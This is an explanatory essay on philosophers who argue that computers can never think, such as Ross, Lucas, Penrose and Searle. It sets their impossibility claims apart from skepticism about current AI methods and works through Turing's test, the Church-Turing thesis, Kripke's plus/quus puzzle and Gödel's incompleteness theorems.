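# Philosophers who argue that computers can never think, and how they differ from skeptics of current AI methods

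## What it means to say that a computer can never think

Some philosophers and engineers who deny that computers can think mean that no computer could ever think as humans do, whatever program it ran. Others mean only that today's methods will not produce a computer that thinks. Both groups are called AI skeptics, and readers can easily mistake an argument against current methods for an argument that no computer could ever think.

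Nine bodies of argument make up most of the debate. They come from James Ross; John Lucas and Roger Penrose; John Searle; Evan Thompson, Johannes Jaeger and Anil Seth; Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith; Iris van Rooij and colleagues; Hubert Dreyfus; Emily Bender and Alexander Koller; and Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and François Chollet. They are listed roughly from those that would exclude the most machines to those that would exclude the fewest.

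### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The impossibility thesis is the claim that no computer, however programmed, could think as humans do. Method skepticism is the narrower claim that no method now known will produce a machine that thinks as humans do. Anyone who accepts the impossibility thesis must also accept method skepticism, since that thesis rules out every program, including those that today's methods can produce. A method skeptic need not accept the impossibility thesis, because a computer running a program that today's methods cannot produce might still think as humans do.

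The fact that no known method works does not establish that every possible method would fail. Perpetual motion machines illustrate the difference. Every one that inventors have proposed over the centuries has failed, but physicists reject new designs unseen mainly because of the conservation of energy. A machine cannot go on putting out more energy than it takes in, whether it uses wheels, magnets or a mechanism nobody has thought of yet.

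A critic in 1895 would have been right to say that no known engine could carry a pilot through sustained, controlled heavier-than-air flight, but wrong to conclude that such flight was impossible. Birds were already evidence that no law of nature prevented heavier-than-air flight, and in 1903 the Wright brothers flew a piloted aircraft with a light petrol engine.

A defender of the impossibility thesis therefore needs a principle showing that any computer must lack some part of thought, even when running programs nobody has written yet. A record of past failures can't establish this. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, suspected that most claims of the form "you will never make a machine do X" came from such a record. People see thousands of machines, each useless outside one narrow purpose, and conclude that all machines must be like that.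 Turing pointed out that many of these limits came from very small storage. He compared the reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

Turing took the same care with Ada Lovelace's 1842 remark that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, an unfinished mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". The physicist Douglas Hartree had read this as a remark about the machines of the time. Turing agreed with him that Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to credit the engine with originality, but did not show that the engine could have none.

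The computer scientist William Rapaport argues in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of human cognition is not computable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. This seems the right standard of proof for arguments about what computers can calculate. It fits less well when a critic accepts that a computer could behave just as a person does but denies that this behavior amounts to understanding. That dispute is about what understanding is, and a theorem about computation would not settle it.

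### What a computer is, and what the Church-Turing thesis leaves open

Turing described a digital computer as having a store that holds information, an executive unit that performs single operations such as an addition, and a control that makes sure the operations follow the instructions in the right order. The store also holds the instructions. Turing modeled this on the human clerks, then called "computers", who worked through long calculations by fixed rules.

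A Turing machine, which Turing devised in 1936, is a mathematical simplification of the same idea. It has a tape, as long as the work requires, divided into squares that each hold at most one symbol. It changes one square at a time, and a finite set of rules determines its next move from its current state and the symbol in front of it. One such machine, the universal Turing machine, can read a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then do what that machine would do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the universal machine is a bare-bones logical model of almost every modern electronic computer. Given the right program and enough storage and time, one digital computer can do whatever another can, so it makes sense to argue about computers in general.

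The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. It is named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, who reached equivalent results independently. An effective method is a finite number of exact instructions that gives its result in a finite number of steps, needs nothing beyond paper and pencil, and calls for no insight or ingenuity. The thesis is not a theorem, since "no insight" is an informal notion. But the evidence for it is strong, because logicians have tried to define an effective method exactly in many different ways, and every attempt has produced the same set of functions.

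There are things no Turing machine can compute. All possible programs can be put in a numbered list, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that the real numbers cannot. There are therefore more real numbers than programs, so for some real numbers, no program can write out the digits.

The Church-Turing thesis does not show that a computer could reproduce what a brain does. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists many eminent writers who thought it did. The thesis is about what a clerk working by rote can calculate. If effectively calculable functions completely describe the workings of the brain, then a Turing machine can simulate the brain exactly, but whether they do is an open question for neuroscience. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls the mistake of drawing a computational theory of mind from the thesis the Church-Turing fallacy. Experts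 make this mistake too. The blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* is by a philosopher who found a perfect example in their own encyclopedia entry.

The thesis also leaves open whether some other machine could do more than a Turing machine. Logicians have described one in theory, the accelerating Turing machine, which takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on, completing infinitely many steps within two moments. Nobody knows whether physics permits machines with such powers. The possibility matters because even if a brain can do something that digital computers can't, another type of artificial machine might be able to do it too.

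### Functionalism, and the difference between simulating and having

Many people who think computers could have minds rely on functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the doctrine that the role a state plays in a system makes it the type of mental state it is, whatever the system is made of. Pain, for instance, would be whatever state typically results from bodily damage and makes a creature flinch, complain and avoid the cause. In the simplest version, which Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* connects with Hilary Putnam's 1967 work, mental states are total states of a Turing machine. On the functionalist view, the substrate (the physical material in which a process runs) matters only insofar as it can support these roles.

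Whether computers can have minds does not depend only on whether functionalism is true. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) show this in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* for computational functionalism, the view that computational organization determines consciousness. Someone can accept that view and still deny that digital machines are conscious, by holding that the computation must be analog, meaning that it works directly with physical magnitudes instead of digits. It is also possible to reject the view and still allow conscious digital machines, provided that the hardware meets some further physical condition.

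A related dispute is whether a computer could instantiate thought, meaning actually have the process, or only simulate it, meaning reproduce its pattern. A program that simulates a storm produces no rain. But a program that multiplies two numbers really does multiply them, and Rapaport gives the example of a program that composes in the style of Bach, which really does write music, good or bad. So saying that a computer "only simulates" thought doesn't show that it can't think, unless someone has also shown that thinking is like rain rather than multiplication. According to the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, a person who rejects functionalism should expect a program to model consciousness as programs model the weather, while a person who accepts it should regard consciousness as a computational process. This distinction is helpful, but it leaves out the two mixed positions that Campero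 and colleagues describe.

### Three things "think" may mean, and Turing's test

"Thinking as humans do" can mean performing as well as a person at tasks such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or planning a journey. It can also mean understanding what words and symbols mean. Or it can mean being conscious in the sense philosophers call phenomenal, which is having experiences that feel like something, as tasting chocolate does. One of these can be present without another. A traveler can order dinner from a phrase book without understanding any of the words, and a dog presumably feels pain though it cannot hold a conversation. An argument that computers will never be conscious, even if it succeeds, leaves open whether they will outperform people at every intellectual task.

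Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a test of performance, in the form of a game. At first the players are a man and a woman, hidden from an interrogator who puts typed questions to both and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In a later version the other player is a man, and the interrogator has to tell the person from the machine. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness waits half a minute and gives an answer that is off by a hundred, as a tired person might.

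Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it after five minutes of questioning. He also asked, without setting a date, whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well, regardless of what the machines of 1950 could do. If "think" means perform well in the game, answering yes contradicts the claim that computers can never think.

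Passing the test counts as evidence that a machine thinks, but failing it doesn't show that the machine can't. Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so different from what a person does that it would lose the game. He said this worry would not matter if a machine played well.

Several of the nine objections Turing went on to answer reappear in later authors. The argument from consciousness came from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who demanded that a machine not only write a sonnet "but know that it had written it". Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person, and that people normally follow a polite convention that everyone thinks. This is a good reply to the question of how anyone could tell whether a machine thinks, but it does not rebut the claim that there is a fact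 about whether the machine feels anything, and that good conversation might be a poor guide to it. Searle makes a similar point about understanding, and Thompson, Jaeger and Seth base their accounts of the mind on living bodies.

Lucas and Penrose revive the mathematical objection, which starts from proofs that any given machine must fail on certain questions. Turing's short answer was that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits. The argument from continuity in the nervous system is a forerunner of Landgrebe and Smith's case. It holds that a small error in the information about a nerve impulse's size may make a large difference later, whereas a digital computer moves between distinct states. Turing answered that a digital machine could still give the right sort of reply. Asked for the value of pi, it could imitate a continuous calculating device by choosing at random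 among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities.

Dreyfus takes up the argument from informality of behavior, which says that no set of rules covers what a person should do in every situation. Turing agreed that there is no such set of rules. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behavior, which are laws of nature that apply to a person's body. He argued that the absence of rules of conduct does not show that there are no laws of behavior, and he knew of no circumstances in which anyone could say they had searched for those laws long enough. As an example, he described a small program on the Manchester computer that followed exact rules to answer one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to work out enough about the rules from the program's answers to predict the next one.

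### Sorting objections by level and force

Campero and colleagues sort such objections along two dimensions and try the scheme on 14 examples. One dimension is the level an objection addresses, based on three levels from the vision scientist David Marr. The input-output level concerns which problems a system can solve at all. The algorithmic level concerns how it solves them. For example, the sorting methods bubble sort and merge sort produce the same ordered list by different steps. The level of physical implementation concerns what the system is made of and how its parts affect one another.

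The objections also differ in force. A degree 1 objection counts against computational functionalism but leaves conscious digital machines possible. A degree 2 objection points to serious obstacles that make such machines unlikely. A degree 3 objection, if sound, makes them strictly impossible.

| Level | What is in dispute | Examples, with degree of force |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output | Which problems the system can solve | Consciousness needs an ability no computer has (3); the computation would take too long to run (2) |
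| Algorithm | The method by which it solves them | Analog processing is essential (3); the physical timing of the steps matters (1) |
| Physical implementation | Material and physical structure | Consciousness depends on physical causal structure that digital computers lack (3); biological organization is too intricate and interwoven (2) |

The same criticism can be interpreted in several ways. For example, some neuroscientists complain that their field focuses too much on the electrical spikes of neurons and neglects the brain's other processes. This might mean that the chemistry itself matters (physical implementation), that the brain's processes are analog (algorithm), or that the computation is too complex for any digital system to finish in a reasonable time (input-output). It might also only be advice about which algorithms to try, which would not rule out conscious computers.

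The impossibility thesis requires an argument of degree 3. Campero and colleagues assign that degree to the arguments of Lucas, Penrose, and Landgrebe and Smith. They give Seth a 2 and Thompson a 1, and they leave Searle unplaced because it is unclear whether he is attacking one style of program or all of them. In discussing Marcus, LeCun, and Bender and Koller, they return to the difference between *K* and *P*. The faults of current systems amount to an objection of degree 2 if they are taken as a sign that every digital approach will have similar faults. If they are taken as pointing to a better kind of program, they are no objection to conscious computers and may even count in favor of them.

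Campero and colleagues made the scheme for consciousness in digital systems, but the cases below require applying it to performance and understanding too. As a result, the same argument can have different force for different senses of "think". Someone might hold that a computer could never understand a story but accept that it could answer every question about the story correctly. That position is degree 3 for understanding and has no force against performance.

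### Three questions for every case

It is therefore important to ask which human feature each argument in this field is about. An author may write "intelligence" or "mind" but give reasons that apply only to consciousness, or only to the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations.

Defenders of the impossibility thesis, unlike method skeptics, then have to explain why every program must lack that feature. Their reason has to come from what programs are or what the feature is. A reason based on how engineers train or write the systems of a particular decade supports method skepticism instead, however severe those systems' faults are.

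An argument that computers can never think may also rule out thinking in brains, or in machines other than digital computers. Brains are an apparent counterexample to any argument that no physical system could think, just as birds were to arguments that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. A defender of such an argument must either give it up or hold that human thinking is not wholly a physical process, and in at least one of the nine cases the defender does the latter. Turing allowed only digital computers in his game, but engineers can also build analog devices and neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits imitate nerve tissue. Campero and colleagues note that even a sound argument that thinking requires analog processing would not exclude neuromorphic machines. An argument that thinking requires a living body might well exclude them, along with every other machine that is not alive.

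## Ross: no physical process can carry out formal reasoning

James Ross, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, denied that computers really multiply numbers. In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), he accepted that calculating machines give the right answers, perhaps more reliably than people do. But he thought that adding and multiplying are forms of understanding, and that no physical process could amount to them, whether in gears, silicon or a brain.

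Ross argues that formal thinking, such as adding numbers or drawing a logical inference, is determinate, and that no physical process is. He concludes that formal thinking is not a physical process, or at least not wholly one. Everything a computer does is a physical process, so no computer does any formal thinking.

Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, has written the fullest defense of Ross's argument. In *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* (2017), he explains that a thought is determinate if there is an objective fact about which of several possible meanings it has. This sense of "determinate" is unrelated to whether causes fix their effects.

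### Why formal thought would have to be determinate

One of Ross's main examples is modus ponens, the rule for inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p". For example, if it is raining, the streets are wet; it is raining; so the streets are wet. This inference is valid because no argument of the same form can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Ross reasoned that anyone who really infers by modus ponens must be using a form that guarantees this. If there were no fact about whether a person was using modus ponens or a similar rule that occasionally leads from truth to falsehood, there would be no fact about whether the person had reasoned validly.

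Ross also applied his argument to arithmetic. A person who adds eleven and eleven is doing something that would have given forty-four for twenty-two and twenty-two. The person need not work out the other sums, and many involve numbers too long for anyone to remember, but Ross thought these were limits of the person and not part of what adding is. In his view, the whole function is present in each act of adding, and the list of answers only follows from it. A device that fetched each answer in a sealed envelope could produce the same list without adding anything.

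### Plus and quus

To support the second premise, Ross borrowed an example from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagined a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. He then defined an operation called quus, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
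| 52 and 3 | 55 | 55 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

A machine that had received only whole numbers from 0 to 56 could have answered all 3,249 possible pairs, and its record would fit plus and quus equally well. Testing it on larger numbers would rule out this version of quus, but not one with a higher cutoff. In Ross's own variant, the answers differ from ordinary sums only after the expected life of the universe. Even an infinite series of outputs might not be enough to determine the function, since two functions can agree on every even number and differ on the odd ones. Nor can any machine produce all the outputs it might have produced in addition to the ones it does.

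Kripke's imaginary skeptic applied the example to people, concluding that if nothing in a person's past settles whether they meant plus or quus, there is no fact about what they meant. Ross rejected this conclusion. He argued that adding excludes quadding, because the two operations give different answers for some numbers. So if nothing about a machine settles which one it performs, it performs neither and only simulates addition, adding "the way puppets walk," as Ross put it.

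### Why wiring, dispositions and design are said not to help

An engineer can examine a machine's wiring as well as its outputs. A circuit that quadds with a cutoff of 57 needs some part that detects whether a number has reached 57, and an ordinary adding circuit has no such part. Several readers made this kind of objection in the comments on Feser's *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012). One of them, a former programmer, thought that anyone who found a calculator on an alien planet could work out whether it added or quadded. This seems right for numbers within the machine's range, because the wiring determines what an intact machine will output for inputs it has never received.

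But every real machine has a largest number it can handle, and Ross can put the cutoff beyond that. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, shows this with a simple wire that receives a series of electrical pulses at one end and passes on the same number at the other. The computer scientist Edward Stabler had described the wire as computing the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives. Ramos-Díaz supposes that the wire can carry at most ten pulses and puts out nothing when it receives more. It could then be a limited device for computing identity, or a perfect device for computing "quidentity", which matches identity up to ten and gives zero for larger numbers. Physics can explain why the wire stops at ten pulses, but not whether stopping there is a fault.

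Saying that the wire would have passed on eleven pulses if it had worked properly doesn't settle the dispute, because what counts as working properly depends on which function the wire is supposed to compute. This reply appeals to dispositions, meaning what a thing would do in circumstances that may never arise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* groups the objections to dispositions under finitude, systematic error and normativity. Dispositions are finite, they include dispositions to make mistakes, and they concern what someone will answer, not what they ought to.

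Stabler argues in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that the usual definition of physical computation survives Kripke's criticism without becoming circular. Ramos-Díaz replies that any appeal to normal operation already assumes the rule it is supposed to establish. Stabler's position looks stronger if the claim is modest. Once people agree that pulses stand for numbers, the physical facts do seem to determine that the wire computes identity up to ten. They don't determine that it does so for every number, and Ross requires a function that covers them all.

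We could instead look to the machine's design and ask the programmer whether it is for adding, but Feser points out that the answer would then come from the programmer's mind and not from anything in the machine. (John Searle likewise claims that computation depends on an observer.) If the programmer's mind is physical too, the skeptic can ask whether the programmer had plus or quus in mind.

Feser also argues that if nothing in a computer determines which program it is running, then nothing in a brain, considered as a computer, determines this either. He concludes that a program in the brain can't explain the mind. He adds that making God the brain's programmer would not help, because the meanings of our thoughts would then be in God and not in us.

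### Whether people add any better than machines

A critic can accept all of this about machines and say that it also applies to people. Nobody has worked out more than a finite number of sums, and brains are as finite as calculators, so perhaps people also only approximate addition. Ross expected this reply and called the drawbacks of accepting it "astronomical".

In *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, Feser (2013) argues against critics who deny that any thought is determinate. If they were right, nobody would ever have added two numbers, which is hard to believe. Their view would also undermine mathematics and logic, and therefore the natural sciences that materialists rely on. Their own argument wouldn't be valid either, because nobody would ever reason in a valid form. And to deny that people add, they have to understand how adding differs from quadding, and that understanding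 would itself be a determinate thought.

Ross's point about validity is weaker than it looks. A person's thinking might fit both modus ponens and a rival rule that goes wrong only in cases too long for any human to consider. Every inference this person ever drew would preserve truth. Ross would say that this still isn't valid reasoning, since validity covers every case. He may be right, but science and daily life don't depend on validity in that sense.

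Feser's last point is harder to escape. Kripke's puzzle makes sense only to someone who can tell plus from quus, and Kripke himself said that "plus", in its usual meaning, denotes a completely precise function. The solution Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein is to stop looking for a fact about what a person means, and to let people say that someone means addition as long as that person's use of "plus" agrees with the community's. The philosopher Peter Dillard offered materialists a related proposal from W. V. Quine, on which speakers count as meaning the same thing if their words don't provoke puzzled looks. The skeptic can ask what a puzzled look means, and Feser answers that such looks are a poor guide to logic. Beginning students are puzzled by the valid argument that the sky must be blue because either it is blue or 2 + 2 = 5, and 2 + 2 isn't 5. Many people accept the invalid argument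 that it must be raining because rain wets the streets and the streets are wet.

So the critic has a real problem, but it doesn't follow that determinate thought is immaterial. Ross also faces Kripke's awkward question of how any state of a finite mind could rule out every quus-like interpretation. Feser replies with an older Aristotelian distinction between words and concepts. A written word is a mark that has a meaning, so the same mark could have meant something else. A concept, on this view, is just its meaning, so it can't be reinterpreted. Feser concedes that this may leave some mystery about meaning, but he prefers that to incoherence.

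This answer is consistent, but it describes what a determinate thought would have to be like without explaining how anyone has one. Materialists could likewise say that certain brain states simply mean addition. Feser would object that a brain state, like a written word, has a nature apart from its meaning. The argument then rests on the claim that nothing with physical properties can have its meaning built in, and no longer on quus.

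The argument may also confuse a thought with what the thought is about. Robert Pasnau accused Aquinas of this "content fallacy", which he compared to inferring that a thought about a red sports car is itself red. Perhaps a thought about addition can likewise be about something perfectly exact without being perfectly exact itself. Feser answers that Ross's claim is about the thinking itself, not its subject matter. Ross holds that the act of inferring has the form of modus ponens, just as the rule in the logic book does. This avoids the fallacy, but it makes the first premise a much stronger claim than the observation that people can think about exact things.

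### Evolution, causes and what we can know

Many materialists think that something outside the brain's present state, such as a thought's causes or evolutionary history, determines what the thought means. On a causal theory, a brain state means "triangle" if triangles typically cause it. Feser objects that every triangle is also a trilateral, a figure with three straight sides, so the same objects cause both thoughts even though having three angles and having three sides are different ideas. Brian Leftow suggested that the brain and its surroundings together might contain the information that the brain alone lacks. Feser replies that adding the surroundings only makes a larger machine, which raises the same question.

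His answer to evolutionary accounts uses Hilary Putnam's example of a structure in a dog's brain that evolved because it helps the dog get meat. Natural selection does not settle whether the structure stands for meat or for anything edible with that taste and smell, because a vegetable product that looked, smelled and tasted the same would satisfy and feed the dog just as well. Feser makes the same point about programs in the brain, arguing that for any program natural selection might have given us, there is another with equal survival value.

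The dog is a good example of a vague concept, but it doesn't show that biology leaves every norm open. One of Feser's readers pointed out that a cow's physical features seem to show whether it is healthy or sick. Feser can accept this because, as an Aristotelian, he believes living things have real purposes. He thinks a materialist who says the same has given up the materialist idea of matter. He also denies that having a purpose is enough for determinate thought, since a match is directed toward producing flame but has no concept of flame.

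In *Ross revisited*, Dillard (2014) raised a different doubt, that Ross may have mistaken a limit on our knowledge for a gap in the facts. Dillard's example is mitosis, the ordinary division of a cell into two with identical chromosomes. He invented "schmitosis", a process exactly like mitosis until some large number of divisions, after which it produces different chromosomes. A cell's past divisions fit both descriptions, but nobody concludes that there is no fact about which process the cell is undergoing, or that the process is immaterial.

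Ross and Kripke both insisted that their point was about the facts. Kripke wrote that even an omniscient God's knowledge could not establish whether he had meant plus or quus. Feser grants, for the sake of argument, what Dillard says about cells, but he denies that the cases are parallel, because Ross's argument is about what thoughts mean and cell division has no meaning.

In that reply, Feser concedes more than he suggests. If a cell can in physical fact be undergoing mitosis even though its record also fits schmitosis, then fitting a rival description does not by itself make a physical process indeterminate. Feser therefore needs a separate reason to think that meaning is different, and his is again that physical things never have built-in meanings.

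### What this implies for language models

Ross's argument applies equally to digital computers, analog devices, circuits that imitate nerve tissue and language models, and no improvement in their performance could count against it. Suppose a language model added short numbers correctly but got long ones wrong. Engineers could find and repair the fault, and Ross would still say that the repaired model was not adding. In the terms that Campero and colleagues use for objections to conscious machines, this is an objection of degree 3 if "think" means understand. It has no force if "think" means perform well, because a machine that quadded with a high enough cutoff would never give a wrong answer.

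Ramos-Díaz directs the 2026 version of the argument at the view that physical facts can account for mathematical knowledge, and its conclusion applies to every finite mechanism, including language models. Catholic Insight's *What Have We Even Been Doing This Whole Time?* (2026) presents a related idea in discussing whether language models could ever be the same sort of thing as people. It compares them to a forgery of the baseball player Pete Rose's signature, which is not his signature however perfect the copy. But a signature is a convenient example, because it is Rose's only if he wrote it. It is much less obvious that an inference depends on its origin in this way, and Ross's argument is an attempt to explain why a perfect imitation of reasoning would still not be reasoning.

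### A mind that is partly immaterial

Ross's argument depends on two premises. The first is that at least some human thoughts are determinate in the strict sense, covering every possible case. He thought this was true of all thinking, including hoping and wanting, but admitted that the general claim was harder to make convincing. The second is that matter is never determinate in that sense, whatever its structure, history or surroundings. This applies to brains as much as to computers, so anyone who accepts both premises must also accept that the human mind is partly immaterial.

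Ross and Feser do accept it, though they don't picture the mind as a ghost that operates the body. They regard sensations and mental images as bodily, and Feser holds that people normally need them to think, much as they need sentences to express their thoughts. He therefore expects brain damage to impair thought. In another post, Feser (2017) compares death to a "full body amputation", after which the intellect survives but can do little on its own.

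## Lucas and Penrose: the argument from Gödel's theorem

Ross allowed that a machine could give every right answer in arithmetic without really adding, whereas the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that for every computer there is a truth of arithmetic that it can't produce but a person can see. The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and published a new version in 1994. If either is right, computers can't match people even in performance, let alone in understanding or consciousness.

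Both men relied on two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### How a sentence can state its own unprovability

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules from which theorems follow mechanically. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. Complete systems exist for Euclidean geometry, and for whole numbers with addition alone. Gödel showed that a consistent system can't be complete if it covers both addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

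He began by turning statements about F into statements about numbers. Suppose the symbol "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2. The formula "0 = 0" can then have the number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, which is 90, and anyone can recover the formula by factoring 90. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can have a number too. Calculation can then settle whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another, just as it can settle whether one number divides another. A sentence of arithmetic can therefore express the claim that a certain formula has no proof in F.

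The next step is to make a sentence refer to itself without using the word "this". Some formulas have a gap marked by a variable, such as "x is even". To diagonalize a formula is to put its own number in the gap. If "x is even" is formula number 400, diagonalizing it gives "400 is even". Now take this formula:

- The result of diagonalizing formula number x has no proof in F.

Suppose that its number is 7,000 (the real number would be enormous). Diagonalizing it gives Gödel's sentence, G:

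- The result of diagonalizing formula number 7,000 has no proof in F.

But the result of diagonalizing formula number 7,000 is G itself. So G is true exactly when G has no proof in F.

If F proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof, because checking a proof is only calculation, which F can handle. That is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. This is the central part of the first incompleteness theorem. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, adds that we need a somewhat stronger assumption than consistency to show that F also can't prove the negation of G. The logician J. Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence for which consistency is enough to show that F can prove neither the sentence nor its negation.

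The second incompleteness theorem follows because F can reproduce this reasoning. F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would also prove G by modus ponens. Since a consistent F doesn't prove G, it can't prove its own consistency.

Each theorem produces a truth that a given system can't prove but a stronger one can. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for arithmetic, can't prove its own consistency, but a stronger system, second-order arithmetic, can. Second-order arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but a third-order system can, and so on.

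### Lucas's contest with the mechanist

Lucas began by arguing that every machine corresponds to a formal system. A machine has finitely many parts, so it has a definite number of basic operations and built-in assumptions. Someone could write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules. Every statement the machine could ever produce as a truth of arithmetic would be a theorem of the resulting system. A randomizing device would make no difference as long as it chose only among valid steps.

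The rest of the argument is a game between Lucas and a mechanist, who believes that the mind is a machine. The mechanist goes first and specifies a machine. Lucas then constructs the Gödel sentence for the machine's system. If the machine is consistent, it can't produce that sentence, but Lucas can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true. He concludes that this machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

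The mechanist may add the missing sentence as a new axiom, but that makes a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. The mechanist may also add a rule that generates an endless list: the first Gödel sentence, then the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and so on. But the rule is finite, so the improved machine still corresponds to a formal system, and Lucas can name a truth that isn't on the list.

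Turing had objected that a person could beat only one machine at a time in this way, not all machines at once. Lucas thought this didn't matter, because the mechanist needs a single machine that can do everything a mind can, and Lucas needs to find only one failure in each candidate. He compared this to the fact that every number has a larger one, although no number is larger than all the others. He accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect.

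C. H. Whiteley replied in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can consistently assert it, but nobody would conclude that Lucas is a different kind of thing from them. Likewise, if Lucas can see the truth of a formula that one machine cannot prove, this shows only that he is not that machine. To show that he isn't a machine, he has to be able to do this for every machine.

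Douglas Hofstadter doubted that Lucas could keep up with the mechanist indefinitely. Each time the mechanist builds in a new infinite list, the game moves to a further stage that needs a name. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene had proved that no program can name all the stages, so Hofstadter expected people to run out of names too. Lucas replied that this assumes minds share the limits of machines. He also pointed out that the mechanist has to invent the new names, while the mind only has to go one step further. This describes the rules fairly, but it doesn't show that a person could always follow what the mechanist had built.

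### Who knows that the machine is consistent?

Hilary Putnam found a gap earlier in the argument. Gödel's reasoning shows only the conditional that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To know something the machine cannot prove, the person must also know that F is consistent. According to Putnam, Lucas was entitled to say he could see that the conditional is true, but he needed to be able to see that G itself is true whenever F is consistent.

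Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect*, a paper he first read in 1990, answered that the mechanist has to supply the missing premise, that the machine is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including "0 = 1", and no mind asserts everything, so anyone who seriously proposes a machine as a model of the mind should be ready to vouch for its consistency. Lucas would ask the mechanist whether the machine can prove its Gödel sentence, and he thought a mechanist who didn't know should find out. If it can, the machine is inconsistent and can't represent a mind. If it can't, there is a sentence it doesn't prove, so it is consistent, and Lucas knows that its Gödel sentence is true.

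But a mechanist can have a good reason for not knowing whether the machine is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, so to find out whether the machine is consistent, the mechanist would have to solve a famous open problem. Someone who could tell whether each formal system was consistent would have a power that no Turing machine has. Lucas can't assume that people have this power, because that is what he wants to prove.

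Even when the mechanist does know, the reply relies on a premise that Lucas received from someone else. If the machine received the same assurance, it could combine it with "if F is consistent, then G" and derive G. Lucas would say that this makes it a different machine, but he has also gone beyond what he could work out alone. David Chalmers (1995) makes a similar point about Penrose in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, noting that a system could learn of its own consistency from outside, for example through perception, without contradiction. Gödel's theorem only prevents it from proving this with its own resources.

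Lucas would have a worse problem if he applied a fixed recipe to every machine without checking for consistency, because his answers would be inconsistent. Cheng discusses a result by the logician Stanisław Krajewski that applies to any recipe that gives, for each consistent machine, a sentence the machine can't produce. A program could follow the recipe and list all the sentences it gives. If the list were consistent, the recipe would have to give a sentence that wasn't on it. But every sentence the recipe gives is on the list, so the list must be inconsistent. Lucas can avoid this by answering only when a machine is consistent. No program can pick out all the consistent machines, though, so he would need some other reason to think people can.

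### Machines that make mistakes

Turing had suggested a simpler reply in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. He said that theorems of this kind don't establish how much intelligence a machine might show if it isn't claimed to be infallible. Mathematicians make mistakes, and a machine that also made them need not correspond to a consistent formal system.

Lucas agreed that people contradict themselves, but he called these contradictions "mistakes rather than set policies". People give up one side of a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent system goes on to prove everything. He thought a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. The logician Hartley Rogers had imagined a machine that would adopt unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and drop them if they led to contradictions. Lucas replied that the machine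 would still follow definite rules for adopting and dropping statements, so one could construct a Gödel sentence for those rules as well.

This reply is too quick, because Gödel's theorem applies to consistent collections of sentences that a program can list. A program can list everything Rogers's machine ever asserts, but that list includes the machine's mistakes and may be inconsistent. The sentences that the machine asserts and never withdraws may be consistent, but there may be no program that can list them, because the machine could always withdraw a sentence later. Turing's way out therefore remains open, but the machine can't certify which of its results are final.

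Human mathematicians seem to be in the same position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* repeats an example from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. Lucas himself mentioned naive set theory, which was part of common-sense thinking and turned out to be contradictory. He argued that we must assume our own consistency if we are to think at all, which may be so, but the assumption could still be false.

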